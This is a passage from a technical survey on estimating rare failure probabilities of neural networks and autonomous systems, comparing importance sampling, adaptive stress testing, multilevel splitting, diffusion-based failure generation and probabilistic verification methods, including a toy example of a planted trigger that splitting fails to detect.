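A simpler way to use the training records is to replay them. The tester runs the finished agent on every start that caused a failure in training, beginning with the most recent. On Humanoid, replay found a failure after a median of 10,000 episodes, far fewer than random testing needed. But replay may never find a failure, because an agent can learn to handle the starts it failed on while still failing on others. This happened with one of the five Humanoid agents. On Driving, the agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, so fewer than 20 of the recorded failures could occur in the test, and none of them made the finished agents fail. In these cases, Uesato and colleagues had to go back to random testing.

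The predictor can suggest starts that the agent has never seen, but it might still give low ratings to a whole group of dangerous ones. Uesato and colleagues argue that this would have made their estimates erratic, because the few failures from the neglected group would have had enormous weights. Their argument is convincing for their own experiments, where they checked the estimates against 5 million random episodes on Driving and 20 million on Humanoid. It is less reassuring for a tester without such a reference, because a neglected group may never appear in the tests, as in the two-region Gaussian example. Uesato and colleagues concede that limited samples would often lead to underestimates.

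They give two reasons to expect this to be uncommon. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the chance of failure. Their Humanoid predictor also compares each start with the 32 most similar ones in the training records, and gives a higher rating when none of them is close. As a further safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests.

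*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) independently tested the predictor on a simulated car that learns to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. In the first scenario, only the car's initial speed varied. In the second, the road also had a patch with different friction, whose size and position varied. The table shows the number of episodes needed to find a failure, averaged over 100 failures.

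| Method | Speed only | Speed and road patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Failure predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Model of past failures | 3,991 | 4 |
| Both models in turn | 3 | 5 |

The predictor again helped a great deal, but Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that its quality varied widely with how training had gone. The agent did not improve steadily, so its earlier failures were sometimes a poor guide to its later ones. They added a second model to generate new starts directly, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the starts that had caused failures. It did badly in the first scenario. They suggest this happens when the failures in the training records are far from those of the finished agent. Alternating between the two models, and refitting the mixture after each failure the predictor found, worked well in both scenarios. However, the counts don't show how varied the 100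 failures were, and a mixture refitted to failures found during the search could keep generating similar starts.

### One failure, the likeliest failure, or all of them

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Once an engineer has found any failure, they can start fixing the system. Finding the most likely failure helps them decide which to fix first, since an extremely unlikely one may not be worth the effort. Estimating the failure probability requires accounting for all the failures that carry appreciable probability.

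Adaptive stress testing is a method for the second task. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a simulation as a series of random disturbances x₁, x₂, …, x_T, such as gusts of wind or the movements of another vehicle. They look for the series that maximises

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)

among those that end in failure, where each p is the probability density of the disturbance in the situation at that moment. Uesato and colleagues' tester chooses only the start and leaves the rest to luck, but here the tester chooses the luck as well.

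A second agent learns by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. Its reward at each step is log p(x), so more likely series earn a higher total reward. At the end, the agent gets a bonus if the system has failed. Otherwise it gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, for example the smallest distance between two aircraft. The bonus has to be large enough that an unlikely failure earns more total reward than a likely success.

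Many simulators don't let a tester set the disturbances directly or see the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues work around this by choosing the seeds of the random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so the agent can return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led there. Their algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. It mostly explores branches that have produced high rewards, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited.

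The search was tested on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. A near mid-air collision was defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found one in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random testing found none in the same computing time. The 18% is the success rate of the search, not a direct measure of how often ACAS X would fail in flight. Many of the failures involved manoeuvres that pilots would very rarely make, such as suddenly accelerating towards the other aircraft as the two were about to pass.

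Some results were more useful to engineers. In several three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X told all three pilots to climb, because it coordinated the aircraft in pairs. Its developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and another did not. Among 2,700 initial situations, they found 10 that could lead to a near collision under ACAS X but not under its predecessor, TCAS, and 22 that could lead to one under TCAS but not under ACAS X.

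The most likely single path to failure is not always an example of the most common kind of failure. Suppose one kind can happen in only one way, and another can happen in 1,000 ways, each a tenth as likely as the first. A search for the most likely path will return the first kind, even though the second is 100 times as common.

### Reinforcement learning that estimates the rate

With a different objective, an agent that chooses disturbances can estimate the failure probability. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, train the agent to imitate the whole distribution of failures. It learns a proposal q(a | s), which gives the probability of each disturbance a in situation s. If π(a | s) is the true probability, a simulation has the weight

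w = [π(a₁ | s₀) / q(a₁ | s₀)] × … × [π(a_T | s_(T−1)) / q(a_T | s_(T−1))]

The simulator's response to each disturbance is the same under both distributions, so it cancels out and the tester never needs to calculate it. Training starts with a mild definition of failure and gradually makes it stricter, as in the cross-entropy method. The advantage over that method is that the proposal can react to the situation, so if a pendulum is already leaning left, the agent can keep pushing it left.

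Corso and colleagues tested this on a controller that keeps a pendulum upright while random forces push it. The controller lets the pendulum fall, to the left or to the right, in about 20 of every million simulations. With 50,000 simulations, random testing's estimate of the failure rate was off by about 100% on average, because that many runs produce only about one failure. The learned method's estimate was off by 10% when it used two proposals.

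With a single proposal, the error was 51% because the agent usually learned to push the pendulum over on one side only. The estimates averaged about half the true rate, and their errors differed by only about 2 percentage points between runs, so repeating the method would not have revealed the problem. Two proposals solve the problem here because the pendulum can fall in two directions. The method also failed in early trials when the agent had to choose many numbers at each step, which limits its use on realistic systems.

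### Mapping the failure boundary

If two or three numbers are enough to describe each test, the tester may be able to map the whole region where the system fails. Moss and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outcomes. For every untested input, the model gives a predicted chance of failure and an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the inputs already tested. The method needs only yes-or-no results and no records of weaker systems.

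In each round, the method picks three new tests, each by a different rule:

- Test where the model is most uncertain, favouring inputs that are likely in use.
- Test on the predicted boundary between success and failure, where the predicted chance of failure is near 50%.
- Draw an input from the predicted failure region, in proportion to how likely it is in use.

The first two rules favor likely inputs less over time, so the tests eventually spread over the whole space. After the last round, the method places a 500-by-500 grid of points over the space and adds up the probabilities of the points that the model labels as failures.

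Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. Each test specified an angle of approach and a distance to the runway, and a flight simulator produced the image. Of 999 tests, 571 were failures, compared with about six expected from random testing. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, and the estimate stabilized after just over 400 tests. Random testing would need about 17,000 tests to measure that rate to within 10%. The runway detector's true failure rate is unknown, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the method's error was below 1% after 999 tests.

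One of these problems has two separate failure regions. With only 90 tests on it, the boundary rule alone estimated the failure probability with an error of 94%, because it tended to concentrate on a single region. The uncertainty rule alone had an error of 4.4%, close to the 3.6% from all three rules together, but only 4% of its tests were failures, compared with 30% for the combination. So most of the accuracy of the estimate came from the uncertainty rule's exploration, and the other two rules mainly helped to find more failures to study.

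This estimate is less protected against a wrong model than Uesato and colleagues' estimate, which uses the predictor only to choose tests and relies on real outcomes to correct its mistakes. Moss and colleagues calculate the probability from the model itself, so the estimate will omit any small failure region that the model misses. They use real outcomes in a separate version for systems whose failures depend on chance. The grid is also practical only when a few numbers describe each test, since two dimensions require 250,000 points and four would require 62.5 billion. Moss and colleagues expect the approach to extend to more dimensions with better proposals, but their runway test does not show this.

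### Diffusion models that generate failures

More recent work uses diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Training adds noise to examples step by step until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to reverse each step. It can then turn random noise into new examples. These models can represent distributions with many separate regions and complicated shapes, which a few Gaussians cannot.

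*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances that make a system fail. In each round, the tester uses the model to generate disturbances with a chosen severity score, simulates them to find their true scores, and retrains the model on the more severe ones. The chosen severity increases each round until enough of the disturbances cause failures. The model learns from near misses as well as failures, so it doesn't need any failures to start.

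Each method was judged by its failure rate, the share of generated tests that fail, and by its coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated one nearby. The true failures came from random testing. In the lunar lander task, a spacecraft must touch down on its pad despite errors in its sensors. In the F-16 task, an automatic system must pull an aircraft out of a dive. The lander tests have 400 dimensions and the F-16 tests have 1,200. On each task, all the methods used the same number of simulations.

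| Task | Method | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy, two Gaussians | 0% | none |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy, two Gaussians | 42% | 34% |

Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail more often than the other methods did, but it covered almost none of the ways the lander can fail. The method is meant to find one likely failure and then keeps producing it, so the low coverage isn't a fault. Still, someone comparing the methods by failure rate alone would have chosen adaptive stress testing and missed most of the other failures.

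In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to generate sensor errors that make a self-driving car crash at a crossroads, given any initial positions and speeds of that car and one other. They trained a separate model for each road from which the other car could arrive. The best result was for a car arriving from the south, where 21% of the generated errors caused a crash. In the same case, random sensor errors caused a crash only 1.45 times in a million, and the cross-entropy method found no crashes.

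The results were much weaker for the other three roads, where fewer than 2% of the generated errors caused crashes. For cars from the north, the figure was 0.48%, only about six times the rate under random testing and below the cross-entropy method's 1.3%. Coverage was only 43% for the west, compared with between 78% and 90% for the other roads, so more than half of the true failures in the west had no generated failure nearby. The cross-entropy method's coverage there was lower still, at 24%.

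Neither diffusion paper estimates a failure probability. A model can reproduce failures in the right proportions without showing whether they happen once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. Importance sampling could estimate this probability if the tester could calculate how likely the model was to generate each failure. Delecki and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

Measuring coverage also takes a lot of computing, because it requires a large set of true failures. Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 for the lunar lander, which took two billion random simulations, or 520 days of computing on a single processor core. For a system that fails a thousand times less often, collecting as many failures would take about 1,400 years on one core.

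## What has been shown when the search finds no failure?

Any of these searches can end without finding a failure, but that result is much weaker evidence than finding one. A failing input proves that the network can fail, because anyone can run the network on it and check the output, whereas a network that passes many tests may still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

Even a failing input needs careful checking. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between formal verifiers. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the failing input, and the organisers run it through the network. Earlier contests accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed set, so one verifier could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct.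 The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly inside the set. Rounding still affects the outputs, so an input that only just fails on one machine may pass on another.

Nearly all neural networks are continuous. For these networks, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that if a wrong class has the strictly highest output at some input, it also has the highest output at every input close enough to that one. The failure therefore has a positive probability if the input distribution covers that neighbourhood. Isolated failing points with probability zero can occur only where two outputs are exactly tied. But the neighbourhood around a failure may be far too small for any search to hit.

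When multilevel splitting returns zero, there are three possible explanations:

- The network has no failing inputs.
- Failing inputs exist, but their total probability is below the floor P_min at which the algorithm gives up.
- Failures are more common than that, but they lie in an isolated region, and the severity scores around it give no warning.

In the third case, the floor gives no protection. The running estimate can only fall, but the actual failure probability can be higher than the estimate.

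### A trigger that splitting misses

Suppose that an input consists of ten independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. The severity score is normally

s(x) = x₁ − 2

which never rises above −1. But someone has planted a trigger in the system. Whenever the second to sixth numbers all lie between 0.50 and 0.51, the score jumps to 1 and the system fails. The failure probability is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

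A tester runs splitting with 1,000 inputs, a surviving fraction of 0.1, 1,000 random-walk steps per level and a floor of one in a trillion. The first three levels keep inputs with x₁ above about 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 respectively. The scores approach −1 but never exceed it, while each level multiplies the running estimate by 0.1. At the thirteenth level the estimate drops below the floor and the algorithm returns zero, although the true probability is 100 times the floor.

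The walkers could have entered the trigger, since the levels restrict only x₁, but the score did not steer them towards it. Over 12 million steps, the chance that any walker enters the trigger is about 0.1%, roughly the same as for 12 million random tests. Repeating the run 30 times would almost certainly give zero every time. Using ten times as many steps would raise the chance to only about 1%, and following the gradient would only push x₁ towards 1 faster. In a continuous network, the score would have to climb gradually at the trigger's edge. But if the climb took up a thousandth on each side, the region with any warning would be only 2.5 times as probable as the trigger.

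Plain random testing supports a weaker claim, which is true in this case. By the 3/n rule, 12 million tests without a failure put the failure probability below 2.5 in ten million, with 95% confidence. The tester who used splitting would report an incorrect limit 250,000 times lower. That limit depends on the assumption that rising scores lead towards the failures, which random testing doesn't need.

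### One bound from above and one from below

Webb and colleagues compared their searches that found no failure with proofs of robustness, using a method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. For a given image and noise radius, this method computes a convex region containing every output the network could produce, then finds the highest severity score in that region. If that score is below zero, the image has no failures within the radius. If it is above zero, the image may have failures, or the region may be too large. The share of images that the method certifies is therefore a lower bound on the share that are robust.

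An image is not robust if splitting finds a failure for it, but it may or may not be robust if splitting returns zero. The number of images for which splitting returns zero is therefore an upper bound on the number that are robust.

For the comparison, Webb and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to classify handwritten digits, first for 100 passes through the data in the ordinary way, then for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's method, against perturbations that grew to a radius of 0.1. They tested saved versions of the network on 50 images. At radius 0.1, computing the certificates used up the graphics card's memory for every version before the 32nd pass of robust training. At radii 0.2 and 0.3, it did so for all versions. The memory needed depends on how many of the network's units the perturbations could switch on or off. Splitting ran at all three radii and showed that robustness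 at radius 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes.

The floor in this experiment was exp(−250), or about 3 in 10¹⁰⁹, but a floor means little without the number of input dimensions. These images have 784 pixels, so a cube of failing inputs 73% as wide as the noise range in every pixel has a probability of 0.73⁷⁸⁴, which is about the same as the floor. An image could therefore have a failing region nearly that wide and still count as robust. In the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, even a floor of 10⁻⁵⁰ corresponds to a cube too narrow for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve.

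Webb and colleagues write that their upper bound can be made arbitrarily tight by lowering the floor. This is true only if the walkers would eventually reach the failures. In the trigger example, a lower floor would mostly have added levels of climbing towards x₁ = 1. The upper bound is valid either way, because it relies only on failures splitting has found.

Verifiers have improved considerably since that experiment. The largest network entered in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, although being entered doesn't mean it was verified. The vision transformers in the same competition have only about 70,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them made them shallow and narrow enough for verifiers to attempt.

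### Random tests with a stated confidence

A tester who wants a firm statement without a proof can use independent random tests and a mathematical limit on their error. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. The chance that the observed failure rate in n tests is more than t below the true rate is at most

exp(−2nt²)

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any network, including one with a planted trigger, as long as the tests are independent draws from the right distribution. But it is a poor tool for rare failures. Estimating the failure rate to within one in a million with 95% confidence takes 1.5 trillion tests, compared with three million under the 3/n rule. It takes so many because the inequality allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no result can have, and rare failures have much less. Chernoff bounds can use the smaller variance, and when there are no failures they reduce to the 3/n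 rule.

Zhao lists methods of both kinds. Baluta and colleagues (2021) combine Chernoff bounds with plain random sampling. PRoA, a 2022 method, uses an adaptive form of Hoeffding's inequality to assess robustness to changes such as rotating or shifting an image.

"Adaptive" here means that the tester may look at the results along the way and stop once the answer is clear. The ordinary bounds aren't valid in that case, because every look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks. Suppose the tester doubles the number of tests before each look, and allows a 2.5% chance of error at the first, 1.25% at the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. If there are still no failures at the tenth look, the upper bound is about 9.9/n instead of 3/n. The bound is about three times larger, but the tester can reject a bad network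 after a handful of tests.

Huang and colleagues (2021) use a hypothesis test to decide whether the share of failing inputs is below a limit ε. The user sets β, the acceptable chance of passing a network that should fail. Deciding this exactly is infeasible for large networks because the problem is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Huang and colleagues therefore sample uniformly around the image and use a normal approximation, which by their own condition needs about 9/ε tests, or nine million for a limit of one in a million.

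Their printed formula also mistakenly uses the variance ε(1 − ε) instead of the standard deviation √(ε(1 − ε)), which makes the pass mark too low. With ε = 1% and β = 5%, a network exactly at the limit would pass about 43% of the time. Taking the square root fixes this, and an exact binomial calculation would avoid the approximation.

### Proving a probability

It is also possible to prove a limit on the failure probability without sampling. PROVEN, a method that Weng and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the network with a linear function that is never below the severity score:

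s(x) ≤ a·x + b

Whenever the network fails, the linear function is also at zero or above. Hence

P(s(X) ≥ 0) ≤ P(a·X + b ≥ 0)

If the noise is Gaussian, a·X + b is a single number with a Gaussian distribution, however many pixels there are. If its mean is −2 and its standard deviation is 0.4, zero is five standard deviations above the mean, and the failure probability is at most 2.9 in ten million. That limit would be certain, given the input distribution, if the linear bound held everywhere.

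However, linear bounds usually hold only over a limited region, and Gaussian noise is unbounded. *[DeepGOF] Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026), which certifies a network that checks statistical models, handles this in its basic certificate by allowing a total chance of 2.5% that any of the bounds inside the network fails. Spread over 3,200 units, this requires each bound to hold out to 4.47 standard deviations. The final linear function gets another 2.5%, so the certified result holds with a probability of at least 95%. By the same arithmetic, cutting the total chance of failure from 5% to one in a million would require 6.4 standard deviations. That is a modest increase, but covering a wider range also makes the linear bounds looser, so the proof may fail.

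PROVEN's main weakness is that its bounds are loose. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) reimplemented the method and used it to check whether digit classifiers stay correct on at least 95% of noisy copies of an image. PROVEN reached an answer in 70% of cases for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, but in under 7% for one with ten layers of 1,024.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed combining proof and sampling. They count a pair of nearby inputs as a violation if the outputs differ by more than k times the distance between the inputs. Abstract interpretation works backwards through the network to find regions that are certain to contain every violation, and importance sampling then estimates how much of each region is in violation. This is a promising answer to the trigger problem, because if the enclosing region were a thousand times as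 large as the trigger, a few thousand samples inside it would very probably hit the trigger. But only the enclosing step is a proof. The method provides no confidence level for the estimate and requires a known input distribution, and they had not finished implementing it when they published.

### Cutting the input space into boxes

Branch and bound improves loose bounds by dividing the problem. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with one box that contains every input and repeat these steps:

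1. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Compute lower and upper bounds on the network's output over each box.
3. If the bounds show that every input in a box is safe, or that every input fails, set the box aside and record its probability.
4. Cut each remaining box in two.

The failure probability is at least the total probability of the failing boxes, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the safe ones. The tester can stop at any time and still have a valid interval.

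This procedure would find the trigger, because no valid bound can show that a box containing it is safe. If the bounds were exact, the procedure would reach a box entirely inside the trigger after about 35 cuts, seven for each of the five numbers.

Boetius and colleagues measured how often three aircraft collision-avoidance networks violate a safety property when inputs are drawn uniformly at random. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The exact rates come from an earlier tool.

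| Network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | Interval after 1 hour | After 1 minute | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 1.12–1.75% | 0.61–2.26% | 0.17–2.92% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.08–0.29% | 0–1.55% | 0–3.31% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 1.97–2.57% | 1.55–3.10% | 0.90–4.13% |

Boetius and colleagues say these intervals hold with absolute certainty, and prefer them to confidence intervals for high-risk uses. But they assume that the probability of any box has an exact formula, and they don't account for rounding errors. Proving the intervals also takes a lot of computing. For the first network, 100,000 random tests would give an interval of about 1.31% to 1.55% with 99.9% confidence. This is narrower than the interval proven after an hour, and that many tests can finish in seconds on a network this small.

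The larger problem is that these intervals are far too wide for rare failures. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, the verifier has to reduce the undecided boxes to less than a millionth of the total probability, but after an hour they still held between 0.2% and 0.6% of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose better cuts by using samples to guess where the boundary between safe and failing inputs lies. With Gaussian inputs, their intervals for nine of the aircraft networks were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide after at most six and a half minutes. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, they were 8 to 65 points wide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the amount of computation can still become unmanageable as the number of inputs grows.

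Wang and Tsiotras divide the problem by whether each ReLU unit is on or off, rather than by splitting up the inputs. Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is linear. With a limit of two minutes per case, their method settled 57% of cases for image classifiers with 3,072 inputs, compared with 7% for the method of Boetius and colleagues. On the five-input aircraft networks, Wang and Tsiotras's method settled 48% of cases and the other method settled 92%.

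Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method never gives a wrong answer and always finishes eventually. In their experiments, however, they estimated each branch's probability by random sampling, so the results are not certain, though the confidence was nearly always above 99.99%. They also tested only whether the network is right at least 95% of the time. For a network that never fails on the noisy copies, 180 random tests would support the same claim with the same confidence. The method will be more useful if it can reach much stricter thresholds, where random testing becomes impractical.

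### An attacker needs only one input

Every method that measures probability is open to the objection that an attacker will look for the one bad input, however improbable it is. In the earlier example, whoever planted the trigger can set it off at the first attempt, despite the one-in-ten-billion probability. Webb and colleagues accept this limit, since the failures may lie in a region below the probability floor. The limit is serious for the digit images, where a failing region 73% as wide as the noise range should be an easy target for an attack that follows the gradient.

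Mangal and colleagues reply that many networks are used where nobody is trying to fool them, so an engineer may reasonably accept a failure on a very unlikely input. Practical networks are unlikely to meet a standard that allows no failures. In support, Huang and colleagues report that for one well-trained classifier of photographs, more than 90% of the regions within 2/255 of an image are unsafe. A raindrop on the lens can change an image by much more than that. A worst-case test would fail nearly every image, and the engineer would still not know how well the classifier handles rain.

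This reply is convincing for hazards that arise by chance, but tiny probabilities can still matter. If a camera runs continuously and takes 30 independent images a second, a failure with a probability of one in ten billion per image happens about once every ten and a half years. Across a fleet of 1,000 such cameras, it happens about every four days.

When someone can choose the inputs, a splitting run that finds no failure provides very little evidence of robustness, and the tester should run attacks or, if the network is small enough, a verifier. Even if an attack finds no failure, a stronger one may succeed, as happened with the CVaR-trained image classifier.

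## What does a continuous, parameterised input space assume?

Most of the methods so far work on a parameterised input space, a set of inputs that a fixed list of numbers describes, such as pixel values, angles, speeds or weather settings. Between them, they make four assumptions about that space:

- The tester can draw inputs from the input distribution and calculate how probable each one is.
- A small change to the numbers gives another valid input with a similar severity score.
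- The score rises gradually as inputs get closer to failure.
- The numbers cover everything that can go wrong.

### A density to draw from and calculate

Random testing needs only a supply of inputs. A company with an archive of recorded road scenes can replay them at random and count its network's mistakes, without a formula for how likely each scene is. Multilevel splitting can't work from an archive alone, because it creates new scenes and accepts or rejects each one using the ratio p(x′)/p(x). Importance sampling needs p(x)/q(x) for every failure it finds. Gradient-informed samplers also need the slope of the density, and branch and bound needs the total probability of any box of inputs.

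If a tester fits a formula to the archive, all these methods will run, but they will measure the failure probability under that formula. The formula is least reliable for rare scenes because the archive has few of them.

The failure-predictor method of Uesato and colleagues avoids this problem. It samples starting conditions from the input distribution and keeps each one with a probability that depends only on the predictor. The density p(x) is a factor in both the input distribution and the proposal, so it cancels out of the weights and the tester doesn't have to calculate it.

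### Small steps

The random walk in splitting works only if most short moves give valid inputs with similar scores. Pixel values suit it well, since slightly brightening one pixel gives another image that looks the same.

Other descriptions are less suited to small steps. A slight change to one bend can make a simulated road cross itself. Angles of 359° and 1° are nearly identical but far apart as numbers. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched for poses in which a classifier fails to recognise familiar objects, and avoided the jump at 360° by describing each angle by its cosine and sine. Car makes and words can't be changed in small steps. If the random walk used in splitting rejects nearly every move, the estimates tend to be much too low. Random testing and importance sampling don't take steps, so they also work with categories.

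### A score that rises gradually

Splitting and the cross-entropy method have nothing to rank when the signal is only yes or no, which is why Uesato and colleagues set them aside. Suppose the score is −1 when the system passes and 0 when it fails, and the system fails on one input in a million. A tester runs splitting with 1,000 inputs and a surviving fraction of 0.1. The 100th highest score is −1, so the first level is −1. Every input is at or above that level, so the algorithm multiplies its estimate by 1 and discards nothing. The next round is the same. Because the estimate never falls, it never reaches the probability floor that would stop the run. The run would end only if 100 of the 1,000 inputs happened to fail at once.

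Webb and colleagues note that, even with perfect moves, splitting is unbiased only if the score has a continuous distribution, meaning that no single value has a positive probability. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) shows that without continuity the usual estimate can stay wrong however many inputs the tester uses.

The error is easy to calculate for the last-particle version, which multiplies its estimate by 1 − 1/N for every input it discards. Suppose a system fails on 10% of inputs and gives only a yes-or-no signal, and N is 1,000. If a replacement may tie with the discarded input, an ideal run discards about 9,000 inputs before all 1,000 are failures, and the estimated failure probability is about 1 in 8,000. If the replacement must score strictly higher, the run discards only the 900 or so inputs that passed at the start, and the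 estimate is 41%.

Walter corrects both versions by treating each group of r tied inputs as a unit. When ties are allowed, the correct factor is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r), which is 999/9,999 here. When ties are not allowed, it is 1 − r/N, which is 1 − 900/1,000 here. Both give 10%. A third correction breaks the ties with extra random numbers. These corrections remove the bias but don't speed up the search, because when the score doesn't show how close an input is to failing, the tester still has to find a failure by chance.

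Ties are rare for an image classifier, whose score is the difference between two outputs. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, so the score isn't strictly continuous. But noise of up to eight steps either way allows 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph, which gives too many combinations for any test to cover. Ties are common when the score is a count, such as the number of pedestrians a network missed.

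*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) reports that existing implementations of splitting are generally biased for systems that change continuously in time. A simulator that checks the score only at discrete times can miss a brief crossing of a level. Even a continuous score may give no useful warning, as with the planted trigger in the previous section.

### Parameters that cover what can go wrong

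All the methods depend on the choice of parameters, and none of them can check whether that choice is adequate. If the parameters can't express some failure, its probability is zero by construction, and the estimate looks no less precise.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that renders three-dimensional models of everyday objects in chosen scenes and passes the images to a classifier. The classifier was generally very accurate on an orange at double zoom, but it failed at that zoom when the orange was in front of one well-lit mountain landscape. A tester who varied only the zoom, with some other background, would have reported a low failure rate that was correct for the space tested but missed this failure.

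### One disc, two answers

The failure probability can also depend on which numbers describe the inputs. Suppose a pedestrian stands somewhere in a disc of radius R around a sensor, and the network misses everyone closer than R/2. One tester draws the distance uniformly between 0 and R, then a random direction. Half of the pedestrians are closer than R/2, so the failure probability is 1/2. Another tester uses the same network and disc but makes every square metre equally likely. The disc of radius R/2 has a quarter of the area, so the failure probability is 1/4.

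Both testers would call their distribution "uniform". At distance r, the first one's density per unit of area is 1/(2πRr), which is much higher near the sensor, while the second one's is 1/(πR²) everywhere. Changing coordinates does no harm if the tester converts the density along with them. If y is the new coordinate for x, the conversion is

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) |dx/dy|

A flat density isn't a neutral choice, because a density that is flat in one set of coordinates usually isn't flat in another. A worst-case test avoids this problem, since whether a failing position exists doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe it.

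The difference grows quickly with dimension. In d dimensions, a point falls within half the maximum radius with probability 1/2 if its distance from the centre is drawn uniformly, but 1/2^d if the point is drawn uniformly from the volume. Uniform pixel noise is the second case, so for an image with 3,072 values, the chance that the noise on every value stays within half the permitted range is 2^−3072, about one in 10^925. A tester who first drew the noise strength uniformly, then scaled the noise to match, would run half the tests with noise this weak and would probably report a lower failure rate.

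### Pixel noise and image transformations

Most researchers have used pixel noise. Of the 15 evaluation methods that Zhao lists, 12 add noise to pixels, two apply changes such as rotation, and one alters characters in a text. A failure rate under pixel noise measures how often a network fails when individual pixels have small, mostly unrelated errors. It doesn't measure how often the network fails when the camera is tilted, because tilting can change many pixels by far more than the noise radius.

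*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) tests changes of that kind. A rotation alters nearly every pixel, but a single number describes it. The method applies random rotations, shifts or colour changes to an image until it can determine, with a chosen confidence, whether at most 5% of such changes would alter the network's answer. If so, the image counts as certified. The table gives results, in percentages, for two ResNet18 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 99.99% confidence for the certified share.

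| Change | Ordinary: right under random changes | Ordinary: right at every grid point | Ordinary: certified | Attack-trained: right under random changes | Attack-trained: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 35° | 76.8 | 26.9 | 32.0 | 74.5 | 15.4 |
| Shift, up to 30% | 89.6 | 62.8 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 61.7 |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 86.9 | 45.4 | 67.1 | 74.4 | 35.9 |
| Saturation, up to 30% | 93.9 | 92.3 | 96.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
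| Blur | 18.1 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 42.9 | 18.8 |

On average, the ordinary network classifies 77% of random rotations correctly, but it classifies only 27% of images correctly at every angle on a grid. A certified image may also be misclassified over a sizeable interval of angles, since 5% of a 70° range is 3.5°.

The certificate compares the network's outputs with its own outputs on the original image, so a consistent mistake can pass. This is probably why the certified share for saturation can be higher than the accuracy. The certificate also requires every class probability to move by less than half the gap between the top two, which is stricter than requiring the same answer. Suppose an image starts at 90% for "cat" and 5% for each of two rivals. If "cat" falls to 45% and the rivals rise to 28% and 27%, the answer is still "cat", but the change counts against the image.

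A tester may not need random sampling when there is only one parameter. Testing every 0.1° from −35° to 35° takes 701 runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues used an average of 5,820 random rotations per image in one test on larger photographs. Random sampling becomes more attractive when several changes happen together, but most of these tests apply one kind of change at a time, so they don't measure what happens to a photograph that is both tilted and blurred.

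Which of the two networks is more robust also depends on the type of change. The ordinary network does better in every row except blur, where the attack-trained network is right more than twice as often.

### Rendered scenes

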